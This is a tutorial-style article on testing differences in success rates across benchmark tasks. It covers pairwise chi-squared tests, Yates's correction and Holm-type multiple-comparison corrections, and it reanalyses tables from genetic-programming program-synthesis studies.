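# Comparing success rates across many benchmark tasks: pairwise chi-squared tests with Holm correction and their limits

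## Runs, tasks and the question a test is asked to answer

Many computer methods can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A search algorithm may draw different random numbers, a language model may sample different words, and a robot may start from a slightly different position. Researchers who compare such methods therefore run each one many times on each task and record the number of successes in a table with one row per task and one column per method. A common analysis compares every pair of methods within each row using a chi-squared test, which measures how far two success counts lie from what equally good methods would tend to produce. It then applies Holm's correction, which raises the standard of evidence because each row involves several comparisons.

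Helmuth and Spector (2015), in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, published a table of this kind for three methods and 29 programming tasks, with 100 runs in every cell. Eight of its rows are:

| Task | Tournament selection | Implicit fitness sharing | Lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number IO | 68 | 72 | 98 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 8 | 16 | 51 |
| Vector Average | 14 | 13 | 16 |
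| Mirror Image | 46 | 64 | 78 |
| Super Anagrams | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Median | 7 | 43 | 45 |
| Smallest | 75 | 98 | 81 |

Lexicase selection's advantage on Replace Space with Newline is clear without a statistical test. On Vector Average, the difference between 16 successes and 13 or 14 could easily be due to chance. Mirror Image is harder to judge, because 78 successes against 64 looks like a real difference but might not be one.

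### What a test does with two counts

In a smaller case, two methods each make ten runs at one task, and the first succeeds three times and the second seven. Their observed success rates, 30% and 70%, are only estimates of their true success rates, meaning each method's probability of succeeding on a run. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two methods have the same true success rate, and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true.

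For simplicity, we can assume the shared rate is one half. The second method's successes plus the first method's failures then behave like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. A gap of four or more successes in either direction means at least 14 heads or at most 6, which happens in 11.5% of such experiments. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis holds. Most researchers declare a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05, so seven successes against three does not qualify, but a gap of five would, with a p-value of 0.041.

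That threshold leaves room for two kinds of mistake. If both true rates really are one half, a researcher who declares a difference at every gap of five or more will do so wrongly in 4.1% of experiments, and each of these is a false positive. If the true rates are really 30% and 70%, the same rule detects the difference only about 42% of the time. That percentage is the test's power against a difference of this size. With 100 runs per method and the threshold set in the same way, the power exceeds 99.9%. (A real test cannot assume that the shared rate is one half, and most of the technical trouble with small counts comes from not knowing it.)

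Single runs are more random than many readers expect. If a method's true success rate on a task is p, the probability that one of two independent runs succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1−p), according to *After the Fix* (2026), a study of how AI agents reuse corrected experience. Lexicase selection solved Median in 45 of 100 runs. If its true success rate there is 45%, two runs will have different outcomes almost half the time.

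### Two tables from program synthesis

The row-by-row procedure became routine in program synthesis by genetic programming. A genetic programming system starts with a population of random programs, scores them on example inputs with known outputs, and builds each new generation by altering or recombining the programs it selects as parents. The search stops when a program gets every example right or the computing budget runs out.

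Helmuth and Spector wanted a benchmark for such systems. They took 23 tasks from iJava, an interactive textbook for beginners, and six from IntroClass, a collection built for testing automatic program repair. Their three methods were versions of one system, PushGP, that differed only in how they chose parents. Tournament selection draws seven programs at random and keeps the one with the lowest total error. Implicit fitness sharing also holds tournaments but gives more credit for examples that few other programs solve. Lexicase selection shuffles the examples for every choice of parent and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the programs that do best on each.

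A run counted as a success only if its program made no errors on either the training examples or a withheld test set. On Super Anagrams, for example, lexicase selection found 14 programs that got every training example right, but the table shows zero successes because all 14 failed on the withheld test set.

For each task, Helmuth and Spector ran pairwise chi-squared tests with Holm correction. Where any number of successes fell below 5, they instead used Fisher's exact test, which gets its p-value by counting possible outcomes. If they applied that rule to a task's whole row of results, they used Fisher's test on 21 of the 29 tasks, far more often than the chi-squared test. Lexicase selection was significantly better than both rivals on eight tasks, and tournament selection on none. Implicit fitness sharing was significantly better on one, which must be Smallest, the only task where it had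 the most successes. Lexicase selection also solved 22 tasks at least once, against 13 for each of the others.

Three years later Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018), in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, applied the same analysis to a wider table of six methods and 25 of the 29 tasks, with 100 runs per cell, or 15,000 runs in all. This time every method used lexicase selection, but they differed in how they turned a parent program into a child. The new operator, UMAD, inserts random instructions next to existing ones and then deletes some instructions at random. It came in three versions, which on average keep programs the same size, shrink them or let them grow. The other three methods were a variant that either adds or deletes instructions but never both at once (HAHD), a mutation that replaces instructions in place at a high rate, and the older "benchmark"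 mixture of mutation and recombination.

| Task | UMAD, size-neutral | UMAD, shrinking | UMAD, growing | HAHD | High-rate replacement | Benchmark operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String Lengths Backwards | 94 | 86 | 80 | 82 | 62 | 74 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 87 | 87 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 58 |
| Vector Average | 88 | 92 | 84 | 77 | 82 | 43 |
| Syllables | 38 | 48 | 21 | 51 | 28 | 24 |
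| X-Word Lines | 61 | 59 | 12 | 63 | 25 | 18 |
| Super Anagrams | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing six methods gives 15 pairs per row. Helmuth and colleagues tested each row separately and stated that they made no comparisons or corrections across rows or tables. Size-neutral UMAD was significantly better than the benchmark operators on nine tasks, and shrinking UMAD was significantly better on eleven. The other three new methods were significantly better on five or six tasks each, and none of the five new methods was significantly worse on any task.

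The last column of the 2018 table uses lexicase selection and operators that go back to the 2015 study, but successes on Vector Average rose from 16 in the earlier table to 43. At least one thing had changed between the studies, because the later one automatically simplified each evolved program before trying it on the withheld examples. This step helps programs generalise, but it is unclear whether it explains the whole rise. A true success rate belongs to a method with all its settings and its scoring rule held fixed, and we cannot tell from a test on two counts which of those settings made the difference.

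### Three questions for one table

A researcher with such a table might ask three questions about two methods. The single-task question is whether they differ on one particular task. The benchmark question is whether they differ over these tasks taken together. The population question is whether they would differ on tasks of this kind in general, including untried ones.

The per-task test applies only to the single-task question. It accounts for random variation between runs. If the 100 runs were repeated with fresh random numbers, the counts would change a little. More runs therefore make the result for that task more precise, but even a million runs on Median would provide no evidence about Mirror Image.

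Answering the benchmark question requires a way to weigh the tasks against each other, and the row-by-row procedure doesn't provide one. In practice, authors count the rows with a significant winner. Helmuth and Spector counted eight for lexicase selection, against one and none for the other two methods. From this and the number of tasks solved, they concluded that their results "strongly indicate the utility of lexicase selection" for program synthesis. That conclusion looks right, and the tally understates the evidence for it. Lexicase selection had the highest success count on 21 of the 22 tasks that any method solved, but 13 of those leads were too small to be significant on their own.

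Tallies can also suggest a ranking that direct tests don't support. In the 2018 table, shrinking UMAD beats the benchmark operators on eleven tasks and size-neutral UMAD does so on nine, but direct tests between the two showed no significant difference on any task. Helmuth and colleagues sensibly declined to rank them.

The population question is harder still, because the choice of tasks is also a source of chance, and another author would have picked other tasks. Helmuth and Spector conceded that textbook problems are probably not representative of real applications of program synthesis. The 2018 study left out four tasks that no system had ever solved, and its smaller follow-up experiments always included the same three tasks, which earlier work had shown to be neither trivial nor impossible. These choices are reasonable ways to save computing time, but they mean that the tasks are not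 a random sample from any population.

Benchmarks for language models have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced such benchmarks. It describes a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random. One of its examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on those questions would not predict success with larger numbers, however many runs each model gets.

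Some recent papers explicitly separate the sources of chance. *CAPRI* (2026), which studies a system that repairs computer-checked proofs, tested five conditions on twelve tasks with three runs each. It notes that three runs of one task are not independent samples of tasks, and it does not treat its analysis across the twelve tasks as an estimate for any wider population. *After the Fix* had the opposite limitation, with only one run per cell. Resampling its tasks could show how much the result depended on the mix of tasks, but not how reliable a repeated run would be.

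*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", on a broader population of similar questions. These closely match the benchmark and population questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, adds that evaluators who simply average question scores may not make clear which of the two they want to measure.

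### How often papers test at all

Most benchmark papers don't use a statistical test to compare results. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of the 445 they kept, 16.0% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. They later describe the same figure as the share that did "any statistical testing". A paper with error bars but no test would fit only the first description, so the share that ran a test may be lower than 16%.

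The figure is also less exact than its decimal place makes it look. One main reviewer coded each article, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement over all the questions was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample contains only papers that introduce a language-model benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence about genetic programming, where tests seem to be common.

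Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites the 16% as the share of papers that report any statistics, and calls statistics an afterthought in AI evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) interprets the same number more carefully, concluding only that many papers lack the analysis a strong claim would need, not that the untested differences are noise. That seems the better reading, because a gap of 51 to 8 is real even if no one computed a p-value.

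Some papers that do test for significance still test each task separately, though they differ in the test they use on each pair of methods. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, compared success counts from 100 runs using a two-proportion z-test with Holm correction, on eight tasks chosen to span easy, medium and hard. Lalejini, Sanson and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime phylogenetic analysis enables extreme subsampling for test-based problems*, ran four methods 50 times on each of ten tasks, used pairwise Fisher tests with Holm correction, and made no comparisons across tasks.

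*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent match to the original design. It compares PushGP with the language model GPT-4o under three prompts: examples only, a description only, or both. Each of the four methods made 100 runs at each of 25 tasks, and pairwise chi-squared tests with Holm correction compared them within each task. With 200 training examples, PushGP succeeded in 56 runs on Fuel Cost, compared with 2 for GPT-4o with examples only and 100 for each of the other two prompts. On Twitter, a task about validating short messages, PushGP succeeded in 56 runs, compared with 11, 11 and 0 for GPT-4o. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that no method dominates. Comparing the methods task by task suits this study, because the interesting finding is that different methods win on different tasks. PushGP and GPT-4o with the fullest prompt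 together solved 23 of the 25 tasks.

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to tasks with no correct answer. They had six language models complete 30 everyday tasks 100 times each and compared the models' choices with those of 100 people. They first tested all seven groups together on each task, then tested every pair, with Holm correction at both stages. Their main result is again a count of tasks, with all six models differing significantly from the people on 21 of the 30.

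Two papers from November 2026 report more than the tally. *TSGP-2* (2026) compares three genetic programming methods by their errors over 30 runs, testing every pair on each problem with Holm correction. It then ranks the methods on every problem and tests those ranks across each problem set, so it tests the single-task question and the benchmark question separately. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports, for every pair of AI configurations, the smallest average difference across shared tasks that its test would detect with 80% power. At the strictest level that Holm's correction imposes on its 78 pairs, that difference is about one and a half times as large as for a single uncorrected test. Readers can use it to distinguish pairs that probably perform similarly from pairs that the study had too little power to separate.

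## The chi-squared test on one pair of success rates

On the Syllables task in the 2018 study, shrinking UMAD succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and high-rate replacement in 28. The chi-squared test uses the failures as well as the successes, so the data form a 2×2 table. The numbers in parentheses are the counts we would expect under the null hypothesis:

| | Successes | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
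| Shrinking UMAD | 48 (38) | 52 (62) | 100 |
| High-rate replacement | 28 (38) | 72 (62) | 100 |
| Both methods | 76 | 124 | 200 |

The expected counts come from the bottom row. If the methods share one true success rate, our best estimate is 76 successes in 200 runs, or 38%. A method with that rate would average 38 successes and 62 failures per 100 runs.

### From four counts to a p-value

Each observed count differs from its expected count by 10. To get the chi-squared statistic, written χ², we square each difference, divide it by the expected count and add up the four results:

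χ² = 10²/38 + 10²/62 + 10²/38 + 10²/62 = 8.49

The statistic is zero when the observed success rates are identical, and it grows as they move apart. If both methods make n runs, with x1 and x2 successes and s = x1 + x2, the sum simplifies to

χ² = 2n(x1 − x2)² / (s(2n − s))

For Syllables this is 200 × 20² / (76 × 124), which is again 8.49.

To turn the statistic into a p-value, we also need the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary once the totals are fixed. Fisher (1925) explained in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* that a 2×2 table has only one, because the totals and any single count determine the other three by subtraction. Statisticians had previously used three, one less than the number of cells. For Syllables, that mistake would make the p-value about ten times too large.

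When the null hypothesis holds, the statistic, which has one degree of freedom, exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of experiments. It exceeds the observed value of 8.49 in about 0.36%, so the p-value is about 0.0036.

Fisher warned that χ² does not measure how large a difference is. For fixed success rates, χ² is proportional to the number of runs. Success in 12 of 25 runs against 7 of 25 gives rates of 48% and 28%, but χ² is only 2.12 and the p-value is 0.15.

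The same gap is stronger evidence when both success rates are close to 0% or 100%, where counts vary less by chance. With 100 runs each, a gap of 14 successes gives a p-value of 0.048 for 57 against 43, but 0.0001 for 14 against 0. The Mirror Image result from 2015, 78 against 64, gives 0.029.

### The same test as a comparison of two proportions

Some papers instead report a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between the observed success rates by its standard error. The standard error is the typical size of that difference under the null hypothesis. With a pooled success rate of p = s/(2n), it equals √(2p(1 − p)/n). For Syllables it is √(2 × 0.38 × 0.62/100), or 0.0686, so z is 0.20/0.0686 = 2.914.

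Squaring z = 2.914 gives 8.49, the same as χ². The two are equal for any pair of counts, because z² is (x1 − x2)²/n² divided by 2p(1 − p)/n, and replacing p with s/(2n) turns this into the short formula for χ². The p-values also match, because a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom is the square of a standard normal variable.

The z-test that Boldi and colleagues used is therefore equivalent to the chi-squared test, as long as both use the pooled rate and neither includes a further correction. Some versions of the z-test instead estimate each method's variance separately. For Syllables, that would raise z slightly, to 2.98.

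### Yates's correction

The number of successes is a whole number, but the chi-squared distribution is continuous. Yates (1934), in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test*, showed how large the resulting error can be with ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability of eight or more heads is 0.0547, but the continuous approximation gives 0.0290. On a continuous scale, a count of 8 covers 7.5 to 8.5, so Yates measured from 7.5 instead of 8 and got 0.0569.

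In a 2×2 table, this correction takes half a unit off each of the four differences. With equal numbers of runs, the formula becomes

χ² = 2n(|x1 − x2| − 1)² / (s(2n − s))

For Syllables, each difference shrinks from 10 to 9.5, so the statistic falls from 8.49 to 7.66 and the p-value rises from 0.0036 to 0.0056. If the two success counts differ by only one, the statistic is zero. Comparing 14 successes with 13 on Vector Average in the 2015 table therefore gives a p-value of 1.

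Yates also reanalysed data that a dental researcher had used to argue that bottle-feeding causes crooked teeth. Four of 20 breast-fed children had normal teeth, compared with four of 72 who had at least some bottle-feeding. The uncorrected test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.021, below the usual threshold of 0.025 on each side. The corrected test gave 0.057 and the exact test 0.065, so Yates concluded that the data did not establish the effect.

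He recommended the correction unless the expected counts are very large. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, call it "unnecessarily conservative", meaning that it makes real differences harder to detect than necessary. The correction is also doubtful for benchmark results because Yates was approximating an exact calculation that fixes the total number of successes as well as the number of runs. With the total fixed at 76, the two methods' success counts can differ only by an even number. If we repeated the Syllables experiment, the total would change and odd differences would be possible too. The possible results would then lie closer together, which weakens the case for a correction.

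### Software defaults decide which version appears

Many researchers apply or omit the Yates correction because their software does. In R, a free programming language for statistics, the function pairwise.prop.test compares every pair of methods. It passes any extra settings to prop.test, the function that compares success rates, according to R Project's *Pairwise comparisons for proportions*. By default, prop.test applies the Yates correction to two groups but never to three or more, according to R Project's *Test of Equal or Given Proportions*. The pairwise function then adjusts the p-values, by default with Holm's method, the first method listed in R Project's *Adjust P-values for Multiple Comparisons*.

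Helmuth and Spector cited R in 2015. The 2018 study doesn't name its statistical software or mention Yates's correction, but one of its smaller experiments lets us work out whether it used the correction. Helmuth and colleagues ran size-neutral UMAD with three different rates of adding instructions, and on Vector Average it succeeded 75, 88 and 91 times out of 100. They reported no significant difference between 75 and 88. Without Yates's correction, the p-value for that pair is 0.018, which Holm's correction doubles to 0.036, so the difference would have been significant. With Yates's correction, it is 0.029, which doubles to 0.058 and matches the published result.

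The default also changes the result in an example from the University of Virginia Library's tutorial *Pairwise comparisons of proportions*. The tutorial simulates 30 students at each of eight schools, all with a 30% chance of flossing daily. By chance, 16 students floss at one school and only 4 at another. With R's default settings, this pair has an adjusted p-value of 0.073, so the difference is correctly treated as not significant. Without the Yates correction, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.028, a false positive. The choice can therefore matter even after Holm's correction, though one simulated data set can't show which version is better in general.

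Users who want χ² to match z² must switch off the Yates correction, which takes a single setting. Schwartz pointed out on the R developers' mailing list that R's function for choosing sample sizes assumes an uncorrected test. A researcher who uses it to choose the number of runs, and then analyses the results with the default settings, which apply the correction, will have somewhat less power than planned. "Pairwise chi-squared test with Holm correction" is therefore an incomplete description of an analysis, and authors should also report whether they used the Yates correction.

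### When runs are not independent

The p-value is only meaningful if the runs are independent, so that the result of one run doesn't change the probability of success on another. In an extreme case, a script might accidentally repeat each random seed, so that every result appears twice. If the real data were 24 successes against 14 in 50 runs each, χ² would be 4.24 and the p-value 0.039. Counting each run twice would give the Syllables result, with a p-value of 0.0036, without adding any evidence.

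Partial dependence is more common and harder to notice. Suppose a researcher trains ten robot policies with each of two algorithms and runs each policy ten times on a task. That makes 100 runs per algorithm, but some policies will be better than others, so runs of the same policy tend to succeed or fail together. If runs come in groups of m and the correlation between runs in a group is r, the variance of the success count is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the runs were independent. Dividing χ² by that factor roughly corrects for the dependence. With ten runs per policy and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and a result of 48 successes against 28 would have a p-value of about 0.035. With a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.08.

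If each algorithm has only one trained policy, no such adjustment is possible. The attempts may well be independent for those two policies, in which case the test can show which policy is better at the task, but not which algorithm tends to train better policies, because the experiment contains only one example from each.

Shared training data cause a similar problem. If all 100 runs of a program synthesis method use the same examples, and those examples omit an important case, many runs may produce programs that fail on withheld data for the same reason. The test can still compare the methods on that set of examples, but the result might differ on another set.

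Sharing seeds between methods usually makes the test too cautious. If run 1 of each method starts from the same random position, an easy position helps both, so the gap between their success rates varies less than the test assumes. A paired test can make use of this because it compares the methods position by position.

### A fixed number of runs

The calculation also treats the number of runs as fixed in advance, which is fine as long as the results don't influence how many runs there are. A researcher who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 will get more than 5% false positives. The two methods can have different numbers of runs, but the short formula then no longer applies.

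Leaving out runs can be just as misleading. Suppose 20 of the 72 failures of high-rate replacement had timed out and the researcher had discarded them as incomplete. The method's success rate would rise from 28% to 35%, and the uncorrected p-value for the comparison with shrinking UMAD would rise from 0.0036 to 0.079. A time-out should normally count as a failure, because the run did not solve the task within the budget. If there is a good reason to exclude some runs, such as a power cut, the researcher should set the rule for excluding them before seeing the results.

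### Small expected counts

The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation when expected counts are very small. On the Grade problem in the 2015 table, lexicase selection succeeded four times and tournament selection never did, so the expected number of successes was two for each method. The uncorrected chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.043. With Yates's correction, the p-value is 0.13, close to the 0.12 from Fisher's exact test.

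The usual advice is to use the chi-squared test only if every expected count is at least 5. Fisher suggested this minimum in 1925 while testing how well a theoretical distribution fitted some data, and he merged the smallest groups to reach it. Yates called the rule customary in 1934. Cochran reviewed the research on minimum expected counts in *The χ2 Test of Goodness of Fit* in 1952. His advice for 2×2 tables, which Kroonenberg and Verbeek quote, also depended on the total number of observations. He recommended Fisher's exact test below 20, and between 20 and 40 if any expected count was less than 5. Above 40, he recommended the chi-squared test with the Yates correction. Two methods with 100 runs each give 200 observations, so by his advice they never need an exact test.

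Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked the approximation by computer and found that a minimum expected count of 5 was too low for 2×2 tables. The smallest expected count had to be at least 15 to keep the real false-positive rate between 3% and 7% when the nominal rate is 5%. But their calculations, like Yates's, hold the total number of successes fixed. They add that exact tests are rarely necessary when an experiment fixes only one set of totals, as a benchmark does when it sets the number of runs. An expected count below 5 is best treated as a warning sign. The R Project's source code, *prop.test.R*, issues a warning in that case but still returns a p-value.

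Helmuth and Spector applied the threshold to observed successes instead of expected counts. With equal numbers of runs, the expected number of successes is the average of the two observed numbers. On Last Index of Zero, for example, 4 successes against 21 gives an expected count of 12.5, which satisfies the usual rule, but their rule required Fisher's test. Their rule is stricter about successes but ignores failures, so it would allow a chi-squared test on 99 successes out of 100 against 98, where the expected number of failures is only 1.5. No pair in their table had so few failures, so their rule did little more than add some unnecessary exact tests.

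The 2018 study describes no alternative to the chi-squared test for small counts, although 13 of its 25 rows contain at least one pair with an expected count below 5. None of those pairs has a Yates-corrected p-value below 0.05, even before Holm's correction, so the omission created no false winners.

### Rows of zeros

No method solved Super Anagrams in the 2015 study, so the pooled success rate and the expected number of successes are both zero. The formula for χ² then divides zero by zero, which leaves the statistic undefined. The same happens when two methods succeed on every run, because the expected number of failures is zero. In the main 2018 table, χ² is undefined for 63 of the 375 pairs for one of these two reasons, including every pair on Even Squares and Pig Latin and ten of the 15 on Mirror Image.

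It is reasonable to give such a pair a p-value of 1, as Fisher's exact test does. A p-value of 1 means the data contain no evidence of a difference, but the true success rates may still differ. For example, a method that solves a task on 1% of its runs has about a 37% chance of failing all of 100 runs.

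## Holm's correction for all pairs on one task

A row of results for k methods contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is three in the 2015 study and 15 in the 2018 study. If all six methods in the 2018 study had the same true success rate on a task, each of the 15 tests would have about a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, would be much higher.

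If the 15 tests were independent, that probability would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. They are not independent, because each method takes part in five pairs. A lucky set of runs for HAHD makes it look too good in all five comparisons. False positives therefore tend to occur together, so more rows have none. For six equally good methods with many runs each, the family-wise error rate is about 37% without Yates's correction.

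The family here is all the pairs on one task, as it was for Helmuth and colleagues, but a researcher could choose a wider or narrower one.

### Bonferroni's bound

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. If we run m tests, we declare a difference only when a p-value is at most 0.05/m. With 15 pairs, this threshold is 0.0033. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%.

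The bound holds however the tests depend on each other, because overlap between false positives can only lower the chance of getting at least one. It is also less conservative here than we might expect. For six equally good methods, a threshold that fully accounted for the shared methods would be about 0.0044, compared with 0.05/15 ≈ 0.0033 from the bound.

The correction's larger drawback is that it reduces power. Suppose two methods have true success rates of 50% and 70%, with 100 runs each. The chi-squared test with Yates's correction detects this difference about 79% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only about 42% of the time at 0.0033.

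### Holm's step-down method

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, recovered some of this power by relaxing the threshold after each difference found. For m pairs, the method works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the largest faces a threshold of 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Declare a difference for every pair before that point and for none after it.

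Software usually reports the result as adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The smallest p-value is multiplied by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, we raise it to match, and we cap all values at 1. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 first become 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, and the last then rises to 0.06. None is significant, even though 0.04 is below its threshold of 0.05, because the method stops at the first pair. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, promoted these adjusted values in public health. They suspected that researchers had neglected Holm's method because he had described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses instead of p-values.

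Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even though its thresholds get easier as it goes. To see why, suppose m₀ of the m pairs have equal true success rates, and consider the first of these that the method declares different. The pairs declared different before it all truly differ, so there are at most m − m₀ of them. At least m₀ pairs therefore remained, including this one, so its threshold was at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive can happen only if at least one of the m₀ equal pairs has a p-value of at most 0.05/m₀. By Bonferroni's bound, the chance of this is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%.

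The proof makes no assumption about how the tests depend on each other or how many of the methods are equal, but it does assume that each p-value is valid on its own. If the chi-squared approximation makes the p-values too small, Holm's correction won't fix that.

Holm's thresholds are never stricter than Bonferroni's, so his method finds every difference that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. According to the R Project's documentation, there therefore seems to be "no reason to use the unmodified Bonferroni correction". The gain is largest when some differences are so big that the method is almost certain to find them. In Holm's example of ten one-sided tests, four null hypotheses were true, four effects were very large (six standard errors) and two were moderate (three standard errors). Bonferroni's method detected both moderate effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's with probability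 0.565.

Holm specifically recommended his method for tables of counts, where he thought the joint distribution of the tests was too complicated for anything but a Bonferroni-type method. He also described a weighted version for researchers who care more about some comparisons than others, such as those between a new method and an established one. Holm's procedure has more power than Bonferroni's, but the confidence intervals built from it are no narrower.

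### Mirror Image: three pairs

With Yates's correction, the three pairs on Mirror Image in the 2015 table give:

| Pair | Successes | p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicase and tournament | 78, 46 | 0.000006 | 0.0167 | 0.00002 |
| Fitness sharing and tournament | 64, 46 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Lexicase and fitness sharing | 78, 64 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 0.043 |

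With Holm's correction, all three pairs differ significantly, so the three methods can be put in a complete order. Bonferroni's correction compares every p-value with 0.0167, and only the first two differences are significant. The third is fragile even with Holm's correction. With 77 successes instead of 78, lexicase selection would have had a p-value of 0.063 against fitness sharing, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

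This pair affects the tally of eight wins that Helmuth and Spector reported for lexicase selection. If we recalculate all 29 rows, using Fisher's exact test for rows with a count below 5, Holm's method also gives eight wins, including Mirror Image, whereas Bonferroni's method gives seven.

### Syllables: fifteen pairs

These are the eight smallest of the 15 p-values on the Syllables row from 2018, again with Yates's correction:

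| Pair | Successes | p-value | Holm's threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAHD and growing UMAD | 51, 21 | 0.00002 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
| Shrinking and growing UMAD | 48, 21 | 0.00011 | 0.0036 | 0.0015 |
| HAHD and benchmark | 51, 24 | 0.00015 | 0.0038 | 0.0019 |
| Shrinking UMAD and benchmark | 48, 24 | 0.0007 | 0.0042 | 0.0084 |
| HAHD and high-rate replacement | 51, 28 | 0.0015 | 0.0045 | 0.016 |
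| Shrinking UMAD and high-rate replacement | 48, 28 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 | 0.056 |
| Size-neutral and growing UMAD | 38, 21 | 0.013 | 0.0056 | 0.12 |
| Size-neutral UMAD and benchmark | 38, 24 | 0.047 | 0.0063 | 0.37 |

The other seven p-values lie between 0.088 and 0.78. Holm's method finds five significant differences and stops at the sixth pair, whose p-value of 0.0056 is just above the threshold of 0.0050. Without Yates's correction, that pair's p-value is 0.0036 and the difference is significant. One more success for shrinking UMAD would also have been enough, since 49 successes against 28 gives a p-value of 0.0037 with the correction.

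Bonferroni's method finds the same five differences on this row, so Holm's extra power doesn't change the result. It does change the result on Double Letters, where size-neutral UMAD succeeded 19 times and growing UMAD 5 times. The adjusted p-value for that pair is 0.070 with Bonferroni's method and 0.047 with Holm's. Helmuth and colleagues reported that growing UMAD was significantly worse than size-neutral UMAD on two tasks, which recalculation shows are Double Letters and X-Word Lines.

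The chi-squared statistic is undefined for a pair with no successes or no failures. If we give such a pair a p-value of 1, it still counts towards m. If we leave its p-value missing, R's adjustment function excludes it from the count, which raises the thresholds for the other pairs. On Mirror Image in the 2018 table, the first threshold would then be 0.05/5 instead of 0.05/15. The five pairs with defined statistics, each with 100 successes against 87, are significant either way.

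### Shaffer's method and the links between pairs

Holm's proof allows for any combination of equal and unequal pairs, but some combinations are impossible. If methods A and B have the same true success rate, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. So with three methods, if one pair truly differs, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true.

*Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Shaffer, 1995) describes how to use such links to improve Holm's method. We divide 0.05 by the largest number of null hypotheses that could still be true together, rather than by the number of pairs left. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% and can only raise the thresholds.

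To find that number, we can imagine sorting the methods into groups with equal true success rates. A group of g methods contributes g(g − 1)/2 equal pairs. With six methods, the possible totals are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 15. García and Herrera (2008) give a recursive formula for this list in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*. Once one pair differs, at most ten pairs can be equal, which happens when five methods are equal and the sixth differs. The second pair on Syllables is therefore tested at 0.05/10, compared with 0.05/14 in Holm's method. The sixth pair is tested at 0.05/10 in both methods, so Shaffer's basic method also stops there, with five differences.

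A stronger version also considers which pairs have already been declared different. Donoghue, in *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups*, calls the basic version S1 and the stronger one S2. After the first five differences on Syllables, no five methods can all be equal. At most seven pairs can be equal, with HAHD and shrinking UMAD in one group and the other four methods in another. The sixth threshold rises to 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and shrinking UMAD's advantage over high-rate replacement becomes significant. The next p-value, 0.013, is too large, so S2 finds six differences.

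According to Donoghue, the difficulty of working out these groupings has severely limited the use of S2, though this is less of an obstacle with six methods and a computer. García and Herrera describe a related procedure, by Bergmann and Hommel, that checks every possible grouping. With six methods, there are 202 sets of null hypotheses to check, and on Syllables the procedure finds the same six differences as S2. Even with three methods, both of Shaffer's versions can find more differences than Holm's correction, because they test the second and third pairs at 0.05. This would give lexicase selection a ninth win in the 2015 table, on the Syllables row.

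### Controlling the false discovery rate instead

Shaffer describes a common misconception that a family-wise error rate of 5% means 5% of the declared differences are false. If all the methods are equal, every declared difference is false, and the correction only ensures that most rows contain no declared differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the declared differences. A row with no declared differences counts as a share of zero. We sort the p-values as before and find the last one that is at most i × 0.05/m, where i is its position in the list. We then declare a difference for that pair and every pair before it. On Syllables, the seventh p-value, 0.013, is below 7 × 0.05/15, or 0.023, but the eighth is above its threshold of 0.027, so the method finds seven differences.

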